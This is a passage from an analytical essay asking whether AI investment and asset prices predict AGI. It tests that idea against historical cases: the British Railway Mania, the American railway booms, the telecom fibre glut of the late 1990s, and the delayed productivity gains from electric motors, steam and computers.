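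*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and a co-author, questions whether falling yields mean that investors have become more pessimistic about growth. It proposes that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The Wachters estimate that this effect could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of a rise in rates. But Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer.

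Investors may also care who profits from a model. Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fall when a developer releases a closed model and rise when it releases one that anyone can download. This difference would be surprising if investors cared only about how capable AI was becoming.

The study is reasonable evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but weak evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap and the study has fewer than 30 independent tests. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a clear response, which would be odd if news about AI moved government bonds, since Nvidia is the main supplier of AI chips.

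### What share prices imply

Shares in AI companies are more directly connected to AI than bonds are. In spring 2025 the essay *Finance and AI Timelines* argued that their prices implied that AI would be a valuable technology, about as transformative as the search engine. Nvidia was worth $2.5 trillion, although an AI that could design chips would make its engineers unnecessary. OpenAI was worth $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing before superintelligence, $32 billion. The essay saw no reason to think OpenAI was four times as likely as Anthropic to build AGI, but OpenAI had a much stronger brand and many more users, which would matter if investors were hoping for another Google or Meta.

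The sums were also small compared with what AGI might be worth. If a company that developed AGI would be worth $50 trillion, a 1% chance of developing it would be worth $500 billion, or about eight times Anthropic's value at the time, before discounting for delay.

The essay predicted that investors would demand profits within 12 to 18 months, diverting developers from AGI research to ordinary products. Instead, coding agents became a way to speed up research and also brought Anthropic rapid revenue growth. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. They closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a lower value for the same close, probably because it is based on fewer shares. The target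 of up to $1.02 trillion in The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) seems to use the lower share count, so comparing it with $1.75 trillion would exaggerate the rise.

A valuation of $1.75 trillion for Anthropic does not require AGI. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the valuation depended on a forecast that Anthropic's revenue would be $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Revenue would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year from October's run rate of $81 billion, much more slowly than it has so far. On Larsen's path to AGI, Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion a year by the end of 2028, about 50 times the forecast.

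Investors do need growth to continue after 2028. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If the requirement rises in proportion to the price, a valuation of $1.75 trillion requires about $630 billion to $820 billion. Revenue on that scale would make Anthropic one of the largest companies in the world by revenue, but it is less than a twentieth of Erdil's $20 trillion threshold. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* estimated that Anthropic keeps 44% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, and would need to keep 70% to justify a price of $2 trillion.

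The share price could also include a small chance that the company builds AGI. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion as an ordinary company and $25 trillion if it built AGI. A price of $1.75 trillion then implies about a 3% chance of AGI. If the ordinary company is worth $1.5 trillion, the implied chance falls to about 1%. Nobody can observe either value, so the probability cannot be calculated from the price alone. Shareholders might also gain little from AGI if competitors matched it, if governments took most of the profit or if it caused a catastrophe. In that case they could think AGI likely and still refuse to pay more for the shares.

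Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs might buy AI shares as insurance, because the shares would pay off if that happened. This demand would raise the price even if nobody thought AGI had become more likely. Prices also move for reasons that have little to do with technology. Anthropic's value rose by half a trillion dollars between the offer and the first trades, then lost about half of that gain by the close. Investors' views about AGI probably did not change that much in an afternoon. AI shares in general had also fallen sharply earlier in the autumn.

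### Where investors get their expectations

Spending and prices add little to a forecast if investors are only repeating what AI developers tell them. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) warned that AI companies were rushing to sell shares on a story about AI's rapid spread before figures on customers' returns could catch up. Developers' plans also influence the hyperscalers' spending. The Wachters' estimate of Amazon's capex for 2027 relies partly on commitments by OpenAI to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's chips and by Anthropic to use up to five. If Amazon builds because these customers have ordered capacity, its spending partly reflects their expectations, and a forecaster should not count it as a separate opinion.

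Hyperscalers have private data on how much computing their customers use, how quickly that use is growing and how many firms are signing long contracts. Their spending is therefore useful evidence about demand over the next two or three years. But the data give them no special knowledge of whether researchers will solve the problems that remain between current models and AGI.

Investors also discount much of what developers say. If Amodei's "country of geniuses" appeared around 2028 and added $52 trillion a year to output, the forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic's revenue that year would be less than half a percent of that added output. A company selling shares has legal reasons to make cautious projections, and revenue could arrive some years after the technology, but a gap this large still suggests that investors gave little weight to his timing.

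## Checking the forecast against the railway booms

It is too early to know whether AI's investors are right, but the results of investment in earlier technologies are known. Railways make a good first test because private investors spent enormous sums on them and left detailed records. Would a forecaster who saw only the investment figures at the time have correctly predicted that railways would spread, when they would affect the economy, and who would profit? The prediction that they would spread was always likely to look right, because people tend to choose famous technologies for such comparisons, and technologies become famous by spreading.

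### Britain's Railway Mania

By 1845 Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway, which earned £6 million a year, and several lines paid their shareholders 10%. Harvests had been good, interest rates were low, and investors rushed to fund more lines in a boom now called the Railway Mania. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell, so the miles authorised each year show how much track they planned to build. Most of the spending came a year or more after authorisation. The figures below come from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

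| Year | Miles authorised | Miles open | Investment, £ millions | Share of GDP | Revenue per mile, £ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 1,833 |
| 1849 | – | 6,032 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 1,890 |
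| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 1,918 |

At the peak in 1847, railways took half of all British investment. The hyperscalers' forecast spending for 2026 equals about 14% of US private fixed investment and 2.4% of US GDP.

Railway companies proposed far more track than they built. In November 1845 *The Times* printed a list of 1,263 proposed railways that would have cost £563 million, more than Britain's GDP that year. Parliament authorised about 8,000 miles between 1844 and 1846, at an estimated cost of £154 million, and companies had opened only half of them by the end of 1850. From 1846 to 1850 they invested £145 million, nearly the whole estimate, and added about 4,200 miles. That is £35,000 a mile, compared with about £19,000 in the estimates. Some of the money went into unfinished lines, so the true cost per mile was probably a little lower. A forecaster who converted capital into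 track at the engineers' prices would have expected almost twice as much track as companies built.

The forecaster would still have been right that railways would spread. Enthusiasts expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and it reached about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. In 1845 the satirist William Aytoun mocked the promoters with a story about a railway through an empty Highland valley. By 1894 there were two railways in the valley that people took to be his model.

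Low investment would have misled the forecaster more than high investment did. The network grew more than tenfold after 1843, although companies spent only £4.8 million that year, Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway, and *The Economist* called the network essentially complete.

### Why revenue fell short

Odlyzko estimates that investors were in effect counting on railway revenue of £60 million a year by about 1850. Supporters of the boom talked of spending that would have brought total railway capital to £400 million. Shareholders hoped for a return of 10% a year, or £40 million. If running costs took a third of revenue, as promoters had assumed in the 1830s, the railways would have had to take in £60 million a year, more than a tenth of GDP. In 1852 they took in £15 million.

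Few investors did this calculation, and many would have settled for less than 10%. But a more cautious version of it fails too. Companies had invested £246 million by 1850. To make a 7% return on that, with running costs at 39% of revenue, they needed about £28 million of revenue, but they took in £12.7 million.

The companies had hired consultants called traffic takers to forecast demand. They counted the passengers and goods already moving along a route by road or canal and assumed, for example, that twice as many people would take the train as had taken the coach. This method predicted revenue almost exactly for the lines of the 1830s, but it worked badly in the 1840s, partly because it ignored competition between railways.

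For the lines that Parliament authorised in 1845, the forecasts implied a 7% return. Odlyzko applies the same ratios to the 4,000 miles of new line open by 1850 and gets expected revenue of £9.1 million. Actual revenue was at most £6 million. At the planned construction cost, that shortfall would have cut the return from 7% to about 4.6%. But construction cost more than planned, at roughly £35,000 a mile, and the two moderate errors together reduced the return to about 2.6%.

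Investors had also convinced themselves that the traffic takers were too cautious. The science writer Dionysius Lardner advised in December 1835 that a railway would double the number of passengers on a route. By June 1836 he had raised this to three times, and by August to four. Passenger numbers grew about that much. The Midland Railway carried 1.8 million people in 1845, more than three times the forecast for the lines that had merged to form it. But much of the traffic was local, so revenue was no higher than the traffic takers had predicted. A forecaster who projects AI revenue from the number of users could make the same mistake.

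British railways also allow a rough test of how Wachter and Wachter infer productivity from investment. In their model, capital and output grow in proportion, so when railway capital grew 2.8-fold between 1845 and 1850, revenue should have done the same. Revenue had only doubled by 1850 and reached 2.8 times its 1845 level in 1853, so the method would have been only about three years early. It would have been little help in predicting profits, however. In 1855 *The Economist* still described the railways as "great failures" commercially.

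### What investors knew

In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, Campbell (2012) follows the railways that were already running in 1843. Their share index rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 in August 1845, and ended 1850 at 734. Dividends rose from 4.4% of the shares' face value to 7.3% in 1847, then fell to 2.9%. Including dividends, these shares returned a total of 7% over the eight years, while shares in other companies returned 57%.

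The newest lines earned the lowest returns. The York and North Midland Railway earned 7.65% on lines authorised before 1845, 4.15% on those authorised in 1845 and 0.07% on those authorised in 1846. Good returns on existing lines were therefore a poor guide to returns on later ones.

Railway spending kept rising for two years after share prices peaked. Companies had already begun building the lines, and finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them for none. The record investment of 1847 therefore reflected what people had believed in 1845. Hyperscalers' leases and purchase commitments could similarly keep AI spending high after investors lose confidence.

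Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, tested the popular view that amateurs were to blame for the Mania by examining lists of the people who subscribed to new railways. Women and clergymen, the usual examples of naive investors, put up 1.2% of the capital, while merchants put up 31%. Railway directors and promoters also invested heavily, and did no better than other experienced investors. The lists have gaps, because one covers only people who pledged £2,000 or more and none shows who bought the shares later, but they are good evidence that people who understood business took part.

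Campbell finds that share prices predicted changes in dividends for about two years ahead. After three to five years the relationship reversed, and dividends grew more slowly at the companies whose shares had been expensive. He concludes that investors were rational but short-sighted, and that they could hardly have foreseen the potato blight of 1845 or the severity of the slump that followed. Odlyzko thinks they had enough information to foresee the losses. Campbell's view seems fair for the first half of 1845, but by August 1846 Odlyzko has the better case. Parliament had by then authorised enough track to quadruple the network, and anyone could have added up the capital and asked where the revenue would come from.

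Share prices may have contained little information about whether railways would spread. In *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, Campbell and Turner (2010) found little evidence that rising odds of large-scale adoption could explain the boom and bust in prices.

Heavy investment does not always end in losses. An earlier mania pushed railway investment to 2.0% of GDP in 1839, much closer to today's AI share than the 1847 peak. According to *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010), that boom was wildly speculative but profitable for investors. The losses of the 1840s did not put investors off for long. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes a third boom that added about as much track as the second and also ended in a stock-market crash.

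### American booms and panics

American railways grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890, despite repeated financial trouble. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after struggling to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific railway. Its failure set off a panic and a long depression. Another panic came in 1893, and by 1894 courts had taken charge of bankrupt companies that owned nearly a quarter of the country's track.

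A forecaster who took either panic as evidence that the technology had failed would have been wrong. The network kept growing until 1916, when it peaked at 254,000 miles. About 63% of that track has since gone out of use, but Wachter and Wachter note that this happened decades later and attribute it to competition from cars and motorways. Investors could lose their money while the railway stayed in service under new owners.

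Railways began to affect the economy before the network was complete. *The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012) links at least a quarter of the growth in Midwestern farmland during the 1850s to the arrival of railways. When railways gave a county better access to markets, about three-quarters of the 20-year increase in manufacturing employment came in the first ten years, according to Hornbeck and Rotemberg's *Growth Off the Rails* (2024). The national effect took much longer, mainly because companies needed decades to build the lines.

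### How much railways mattered

After more than a century, economists' estimates of how much railways helped the American economy still differ by a factor of ten.

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel calculated the extra cost of doing without railways in 1890. Moving a ton of goods one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon, so places far from water would have suffered most. He estimated the total saving from railways, which he called the "social savings", at 2.7% of GDP. He considered this an upper limit because it assumed that people would have kept shipping the same goods at the higher cost, when in practice they would have shipped less. Hornbeck (2025) explains in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* that Fogel's result implies no single technology can drive much economic growth.

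In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) used land prices instead. They calculated each county's "market access", which is higher when a county can reach more people at lower transport cost, and measured how much farmland values rose as market access improved between 1870 and 1890. From this they estimated that, without railways, farmland would have lost 60% of its value, equivalent to 3.2% of GDP a year.

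Both calculations assume that businesses already produce the right amount, so that an extra dollar spent on labour or materials yields a dollar of goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg drop this assumption. In census data, manufacturers' costs averaged only 80% of their revenue, which suggests that market power, difficulty borrowing or something similar kept production too low. If $80 of extra inputs produces $100 of goods, anything that leads firms to expand that much creates $20 of value that neither freight savings nor land prices capture. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that losing the railways would have cost 26.7% of GDP in 1890.

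Most of that loss comes from having fewer people. The estimate assumes wages stay the same and fewer immigrants come, which leaves the population 66% smaller. If the population stays the same instead, the loss is 5.5%, in addition to Fogel's 2.7%, but workers are about a third worse off. Removing only immigrants and their American-born children gives a loss of 14%. The main estimate falls to 16.5% if only manufacturing was inefficient.

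Hornbeck and Rotemberg make a good case that Fogel's figure is not an upper limit. But their 26.7% mostly measures how much railways enlarged the economy, not how much richer they made each person. It also leaves out any effect on invention. A forecaster could not have used the investment figures to decide which of these estimates to believe, since the estimates all describe the same railways.

More spending did not reliably produce a larger effect, either. The 1880s were the busiest decade of American railway construction, but if companies had stopped building in 1880, productivity in 1890 would have been only 2.6% lower. The much smaller amount of track laid in the 1850s added 6.7 percentage points to productivity.

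Little of the benefit went to the people who financed the railways. By 1890 American railways had cost about $8 billion and earned their owners and lenders 3.5% a year. Adding the gains to landowners and the rest of the economy brings the return to 48% a year, so the owners and lenders received about 7% of the total. If AI developers also keep such a small share of the benefit, the lower revenue thresholds are more realistic than the higher ones.

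Investment predicted whether railways would spread much better than it predicted when they would spread, how much they would add to the economy or who would profit. Even its success in predicting their spread is only partly relevant to AGI, because trains already worked in 1845 and investors were mostly paying for more track. AI investors are also paying to spread existing models, but AGI may require abilities that those models lack, and the railway booms can't show whether investment would produce them.

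## Checking the forecast against the telecom fibre boom

Railway investors misjudged traffic, building costs and competition all at once, so it is hard to say how much each error mattered. The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s is easier to analyse because researchers measured the growth of both traffic and capacity. From about 1996, American telecom companies raced to lay glass cables that carry data as pulses of light. Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecom investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP, compared with 1.2% for AI in 2025 and a forecast 2.4% for 2026.

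Spending on telecom equipment grew 17% a year from 1995 to 2000 and then fell 24% in 2001, according to an economist quoted in The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). The price of a high-speed link between New York and Los Angeles fell much faster, from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002, according to Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Internet traffic roughly quadrupled in those two years, but a carrier that sold four times as much capacity at the new price would have earned less than half as much as before.

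Many carriers could not repay the money they had borrowed to build networks. Global Crossing, Williams Communications and Net2000 filed for bankruptcy, and WorldCom followed in July 2002 with what was then the largest American bankruptcy. That month Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told a Senate committee that telecom companies had lost about $2 trillion of market value in two years and owed about $1 trillion. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post that draws on *The Economist* and Odlyzko, puts spending on unneeded networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere.

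### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Much of this spending relied on a single statistic about the growth of internet traffic, which had been nearly true for a short time. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates that the main American internet links carried 16 terabytes of data in December 1994 and 1,500 in December 1996, a doubling about every 112 days. In 1997 growth fell back to roughly a doubling each year, as in the early 1990s. Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T, had already published this finding in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998).

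The faster rate became famous anyway. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated in its introduction that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". Six pages later it attributed this estimate to UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom. The news agency AP attributed the figure to the government. In a 2010 message to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko wrote that the department had cited a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell.

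Odlyzko found that nearly all of UUNET's statements from 1998 to 2000 described the capacity of its own network rather than the traffic on it. A carrier can add capacity as fast as it can pay for it, so those figures reflected the demand UUNET expected, not actual use. Equipment shortages had held back traffic in 1997, and when suppliers caught up, carriers expanded their networks very quickly. This added to the confusion because the expansion looked like proof that demand was still growing extremely fast.

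Many people in the industry knew the claim was false. Odlyzko asked engineers about the period and summarised their answers in NANOG's *off-topic*. Those at large networks could see how much traffic they exchanged with UUNET and had stopped believing the claim by the late 1990s. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others found the claim useful when asking for bigger budgets. At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet division was still telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. When Odlyzko showed its managers that AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold in a market that was only doubling, many seemed disappointed, even though this meant the company was gaining market share.

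The table shows what each rate implies over three years, starting from the 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes that Coffman and Odlyzko estimate for December 1997.

| | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Terabytes in December 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | 12.6-fold | about 2,000-fold | 5 million to 8 million |
| Doubling every year | 2-fold | 8-fold | 20,000 to 32,000 |
| Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate of actual traffic | – | – | 20,000 to 35,000 |

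Simple arithmetic would have shown that the claim was false. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each American user would have been receiving about 5 million bits per second, day and night. Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that most people then connected through modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet in late 2000 the head of the carrier Level 3 was still using the claim to assure financial analysts that fibre would remain scarce.

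### How better optics created the glut

The false growth rate explains why companies wanted so much capacity, but they did not lay much more cable than demand required. Odlyzko writes in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that the length of American long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew about fourfold.

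Demand grew so little because the internet was still a small part of the network. In 1997 it used 10% of long-distance bandwidth, and its use was doubling each year. Private data lines used 45% and grew 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and grew 10% a year. At those rates, the total quadruples in four years. Investors made a second mistake by applying the internet's growth rate to the whole network.

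Most of the glut came from an improvement called wavelength-division multiplexing. Light of different colours can travel along the same fibre without interfering, so a carrier can send a separate stream of data on each colour. It only has to replace the equipment at the ends of the cable, without digging anything up. Odlyzko estimates that this raised the capacity of each fibre 100-fold in the same four years. With five times as much fibre, total potential capacity grew about 500-fold. By late 2002, average traffic on American internet backbones was less than half of what one fibre carrying 80 colours could handle, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. (A real network still needs many fibres, because traffic goes to many places and has peaks well above the average.)

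Even this would not have been enough if the 100-day claim had been true, because internet traffic alone would have grown to about 2,500 times the whole network's 1997 demand. Engineers had improved the technology so quickly that it could serve more demand than existed. A forecaster who correctly predicted demand and the amount of cable would still have missed the glut unless they also predicted the progress in optics.

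People at the time disagreed about how much capacity was idle. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put use of the long-distance backbone below 3% in April 2001. The consultancy TeleChoice examined 22 major routes and found that on 14 of them, demand was at least 70% of supply, the usual signal to expand (Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut*). Both figures could be right, because TeleChoice counted only "lit" fibre, which already had working equipment at its ends. Carriers have normally lit only 30% to 60% of their fibre (Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*), so unlit fibre alone does not prove overbuilding. The carrier Qwest told regulators that lighting fibre cost one to two times as much as laying the cable (Shread, 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). The collapse in prices is better evidence of a glut than either percentage.

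### Loans from equipment makers

Suppliers kept the boom going by lending customers the money to buy their equipment. Suppose an equipment maker lends a new carrier $100 million, and the carrier spends it on that company's switches. The supplier reports $100 million of sales, its growth impresses investors, and a higher share price makes it easier to raise money for more loans. But no outside customer has yet paid for anything. If the carrier fails, the supplier loses both the loan and a buyer, and its earlier sales will have overstated demand.

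By 2000, Lucent, then the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised customers roughly $8 billion of such financing. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one carrier, Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001. A forecaster using equipment sales to measure demand would have counted the sales funded by these loans.

### Spread, timing and profit

As in the railway booms, investors correctly expected the technology to spread but misjudged the timing, partly because they built the long-distance network well before the connections to people's homes. Gerena reports that even in cities where broadband had been available for several years, usually no more than 10% of the market bought it. Odlyzko found that new online services took about a decade to spread widely, much as earlier technologies had.

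How long traffic took to fill the network depends on what counts as the network. Between 1997 and 2001, potential capacity grew about 125 times as much as demand. Demand would then have caught up around 2008 if it had doubled every year, or around 2013 if it had grown 50% a year. *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (Odlyzko, 2017) describes a long decline in the growth rate despite huge potential sources of new demand.

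In a later message to NANOG, Odlyzko gave his impression that carriers never used much of the fibre laid around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. Carriers had often buried four pipes and put cable in only one, so some of them ran the new fibre through the empty pipes. If he is right, the trenches dug during the boom proved more useful than the fibre laid in them, but he had no comprehensive data and asked engineers for more.

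Little of the profit went to the builders. An industry analyst quoted by Gerena said buyers could pick up bankrupt companies' assets for "one cent on the dollar". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave a less extreme figure. According to the consultancy Caslon, it estimated that American-owned international networks worth over $30 billion sold for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. The new owners could charge low prices and still make money. Smaller carriers such as US LEC leased cheap capacity to expand, and internet users gained too.

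### Fibre and AI chips

AI data centres resemble the fibre networks in some ways, but chips age much faster than cables, so a glut of chips would clear sooner. If a quarter of them go out of use each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, a stock twice as large as customers need would shrink to the right size in about two and a half years, even if demand did not grow. Odlyzko observed in 2002 that the surplus of network equipment was less severe than the surplus of fibre because the equipment went out of date.

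Because chips age quickly, an AI crash would also leave fewer useful assets than the telecom crash did. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy cheap assets after an AI bust, as other buyers did after the telecom bust. They would have only a few years to use the chips. Buildings and grid connections, which make up about a third of a data centre's cost in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, last longer and could be put to use after a crash, as the empty telecom pipes were.

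Full use of today's AI chips is weak evidence of demand for the much larger capacity that companies have ordered for 2028. The most common argument against the comparison is that these chips are busy, while most of the fibre was dark. Anthropic was paying high prices for extra computing this year, the opposite of what carriers experienced in 2001. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (Khanna, 2026) recalls that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in 2025 of idle chips that he could not "plug in", because he was short of power rather than customers. But the telecom boom also began with a real shortage, and TeleChoice found busy routes in the middle of the glut.

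Differences in funding affect how much damage a bust would do more than how likely one is. New carriers borrowed against revenue they did not yet have, while most hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses and could write off a bad investment without going bankrupt. Cash also lets a company keep building for longer after demand disappoints. This difference is shrinking as hyperscalers borrow more. In an opinion piece in *AI*, Som (2026) puts debt at about 32% of hyperscalers' capex by mid-2026, up from 9% in fiscal 2024, and names Oracle as the most likely place for trouble to start.

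The closest parallel to better optics is more efficient AI. The investment bank Jefferies warned in June that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was about as good as the leading American models at a quarter of the cost, according to ANI's *Jefferies* (2026). If the whole saving came from using less computing, existing chips could do four times as much work. Efficiency is also improving faster than it did in telecoms, where a 100-fold gain in four years meant about 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least ninefold a year.

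The usual reply is the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can lead people to do so much more with it that total consumption rises. Telecom data give this only limited support, because cheap capacity did not create demand nearly as fast as the industry had promised. When the British academic network doubled the capacity of its link to America in 1998, it announced that usage had risen quickly, but Coffman and Odlyzko's figures show that traffic grew by less than a third. Traffic between Swiss universities and America kept growing at its usual rate when their link was expanded.

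AI has done better than fibre so far. Revenue per unit of computing power held roughly level through 2025 despite huge gains in efficiency, because customers moved to better models and gave them longer tasks. A developer can often get a better answer by using more computing power, whereas a telephone company could not make a call worth more by using 100 times as much bandwidth. Agents can also work without a person at the keyboard, so the hours people spend online limit their use less. The danger for investors is that customers may decide last year's quality is good enough. Efficiency gains would then free up chips instead of producing better answers. As with fibre, this would probably show up in falling rental prices before it showed up in company accounts.

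Usage volumes would be a poor warning sign of stalling revenue. At the end of 2000, American mobile phones carried less than a tenth as much data as the internet backbones, but mobile companies earned about twice as much as internet providers earned from connections. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) could likewise keep growing rapidly while revenue stalled.

Developers could also run research on surplus chips, a use that surplus fibre lacked. In Epoch AI's cost model, running costs are only about a tenth of a data centre's yearly cost, so a developer that bought or rented capacity cheaply after a crash could afford many more experiments. A bust that ruined investors might therefore speed up research for a year or two. After that, the chips would be ageing, and progress would depend on whether anyone was still willing to pay for new ones.

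## Estimating delays and false alarms from other technologies

Railways and fibre-optic cables both turned out to be useful, so neither can show how often heavy investment fails to produce a useful technology. Estimating that, and how long an economy takes to change after heavy investment in a technology, requires a wider set of cases.

### Why the effects come late

A 1995 theory by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg helps to explain the delay. They argued that a general-purpose technology opens up opportunities for further inventions instead of offering a finished solution. An electric motor alone saved a factory some coal, but the larger gain came from a different kind of factory built around motors, which engineers first had to design.

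The two kinds of invention depend on each other. Motor makers improve their product faster when they have many customers, and customers are more willing to rebuild around motors they expect to improve. Neither side collects the full benefit it creates for the other, so both invest less, and later, than would be best for the economy.

Industries also adopt a new technology at different times. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) modelled this and found a series of two-phase cycles before sustained growth began. A forecaster watching national statistics could therefore see several false starts.

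### Electric motors in American factories

The best-documented delay is the one the economic historian Paul David described in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The table combines his productivity figures with motors' share of factory power. The shares for the first two years come from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, and those for the last two come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

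| Year | Motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use. The first electric motors replaced only the engine, and factories kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they gave one to each machine. They could then use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

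David and Wright think factories were slow to electrify mainly because owners had little reason to scrap steam-era plants that still worked. Electricity from utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. In the three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

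Devine's figures show that a forecaster who expected this surge to arrive with the investment would have been about twenty years early. Between 1899 and 1919, manufacturers' capital more than tripled while their output only slightly more than doubled. In the 1920s, output rose 64%, although capital grew only 8% and working hours fell.

Changes in the labor market contributed to the surge along with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think the decade was extraordinary because these changes coincided with electrification, so part of the timing was luck.

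The length of the delay also depends on the date it is measured from. It is 36 years from the first use in a factory, 20 years from when motors supplied 5% of the power, and zero from when they supplied half.

### Steam and computers

Steam took longer to raise productivity. Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that it added almost nothing to British productivity before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, about 80 to 100 years after James Watt's 1769 patent. Watt's engines used a lot of coal, and steam became cheap enough for most uses only when engineers learned to run engines at high pressure.

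The delay was shorter for computers than for electricity. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and American productivity growth picked up around 1995. However, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that productivity slowed more in the computer era than in the electrical one, and that electricity spread more broadly.

Historians chose the starting dates for these delays of roughly 80, 36 and 24 years already knowing how each technology had turned out, so the apparent trend toward shorter delays may be misleading. AI has no agreed starting date. If its delay were as long as the computer's, the productivity surge would come in 2036 counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012, or in 2046 counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

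### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may be a measurement error. When a firm pays staff to reorganise its work around a new technology, it is investing, but statisticians mostly record the wages as a cost and do not count the new way of working as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that this makes measured productivity growth too low at first and too high later.

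Suppose a firm's workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, a tenth of them stop making goods and redesign the business instead.

| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| Value of redesign work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured change in productivity | – | −10% | +5% |
| True change in productivity | – | 0 | +2% |

The firm has invested 20 units in the redesign. If investors need a 15% return, 3 of the 5 extra units are the return on that investment and only 2 are a real gain in efficiency. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in a J shape.

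Official figures seem to understate productivity, but only modestly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that true American productivity was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. In 2018 they found that the effect of AI was small but growing.

The J-curve makes weak productivity figures less informative to a forecaster, because they would look much the same whether firms were building something valuable or wasting their money. Weak figures still aren't evidence of later gains, so anyone who explains them with the J-curve should be able to identify the firms that are redesigning how they work.

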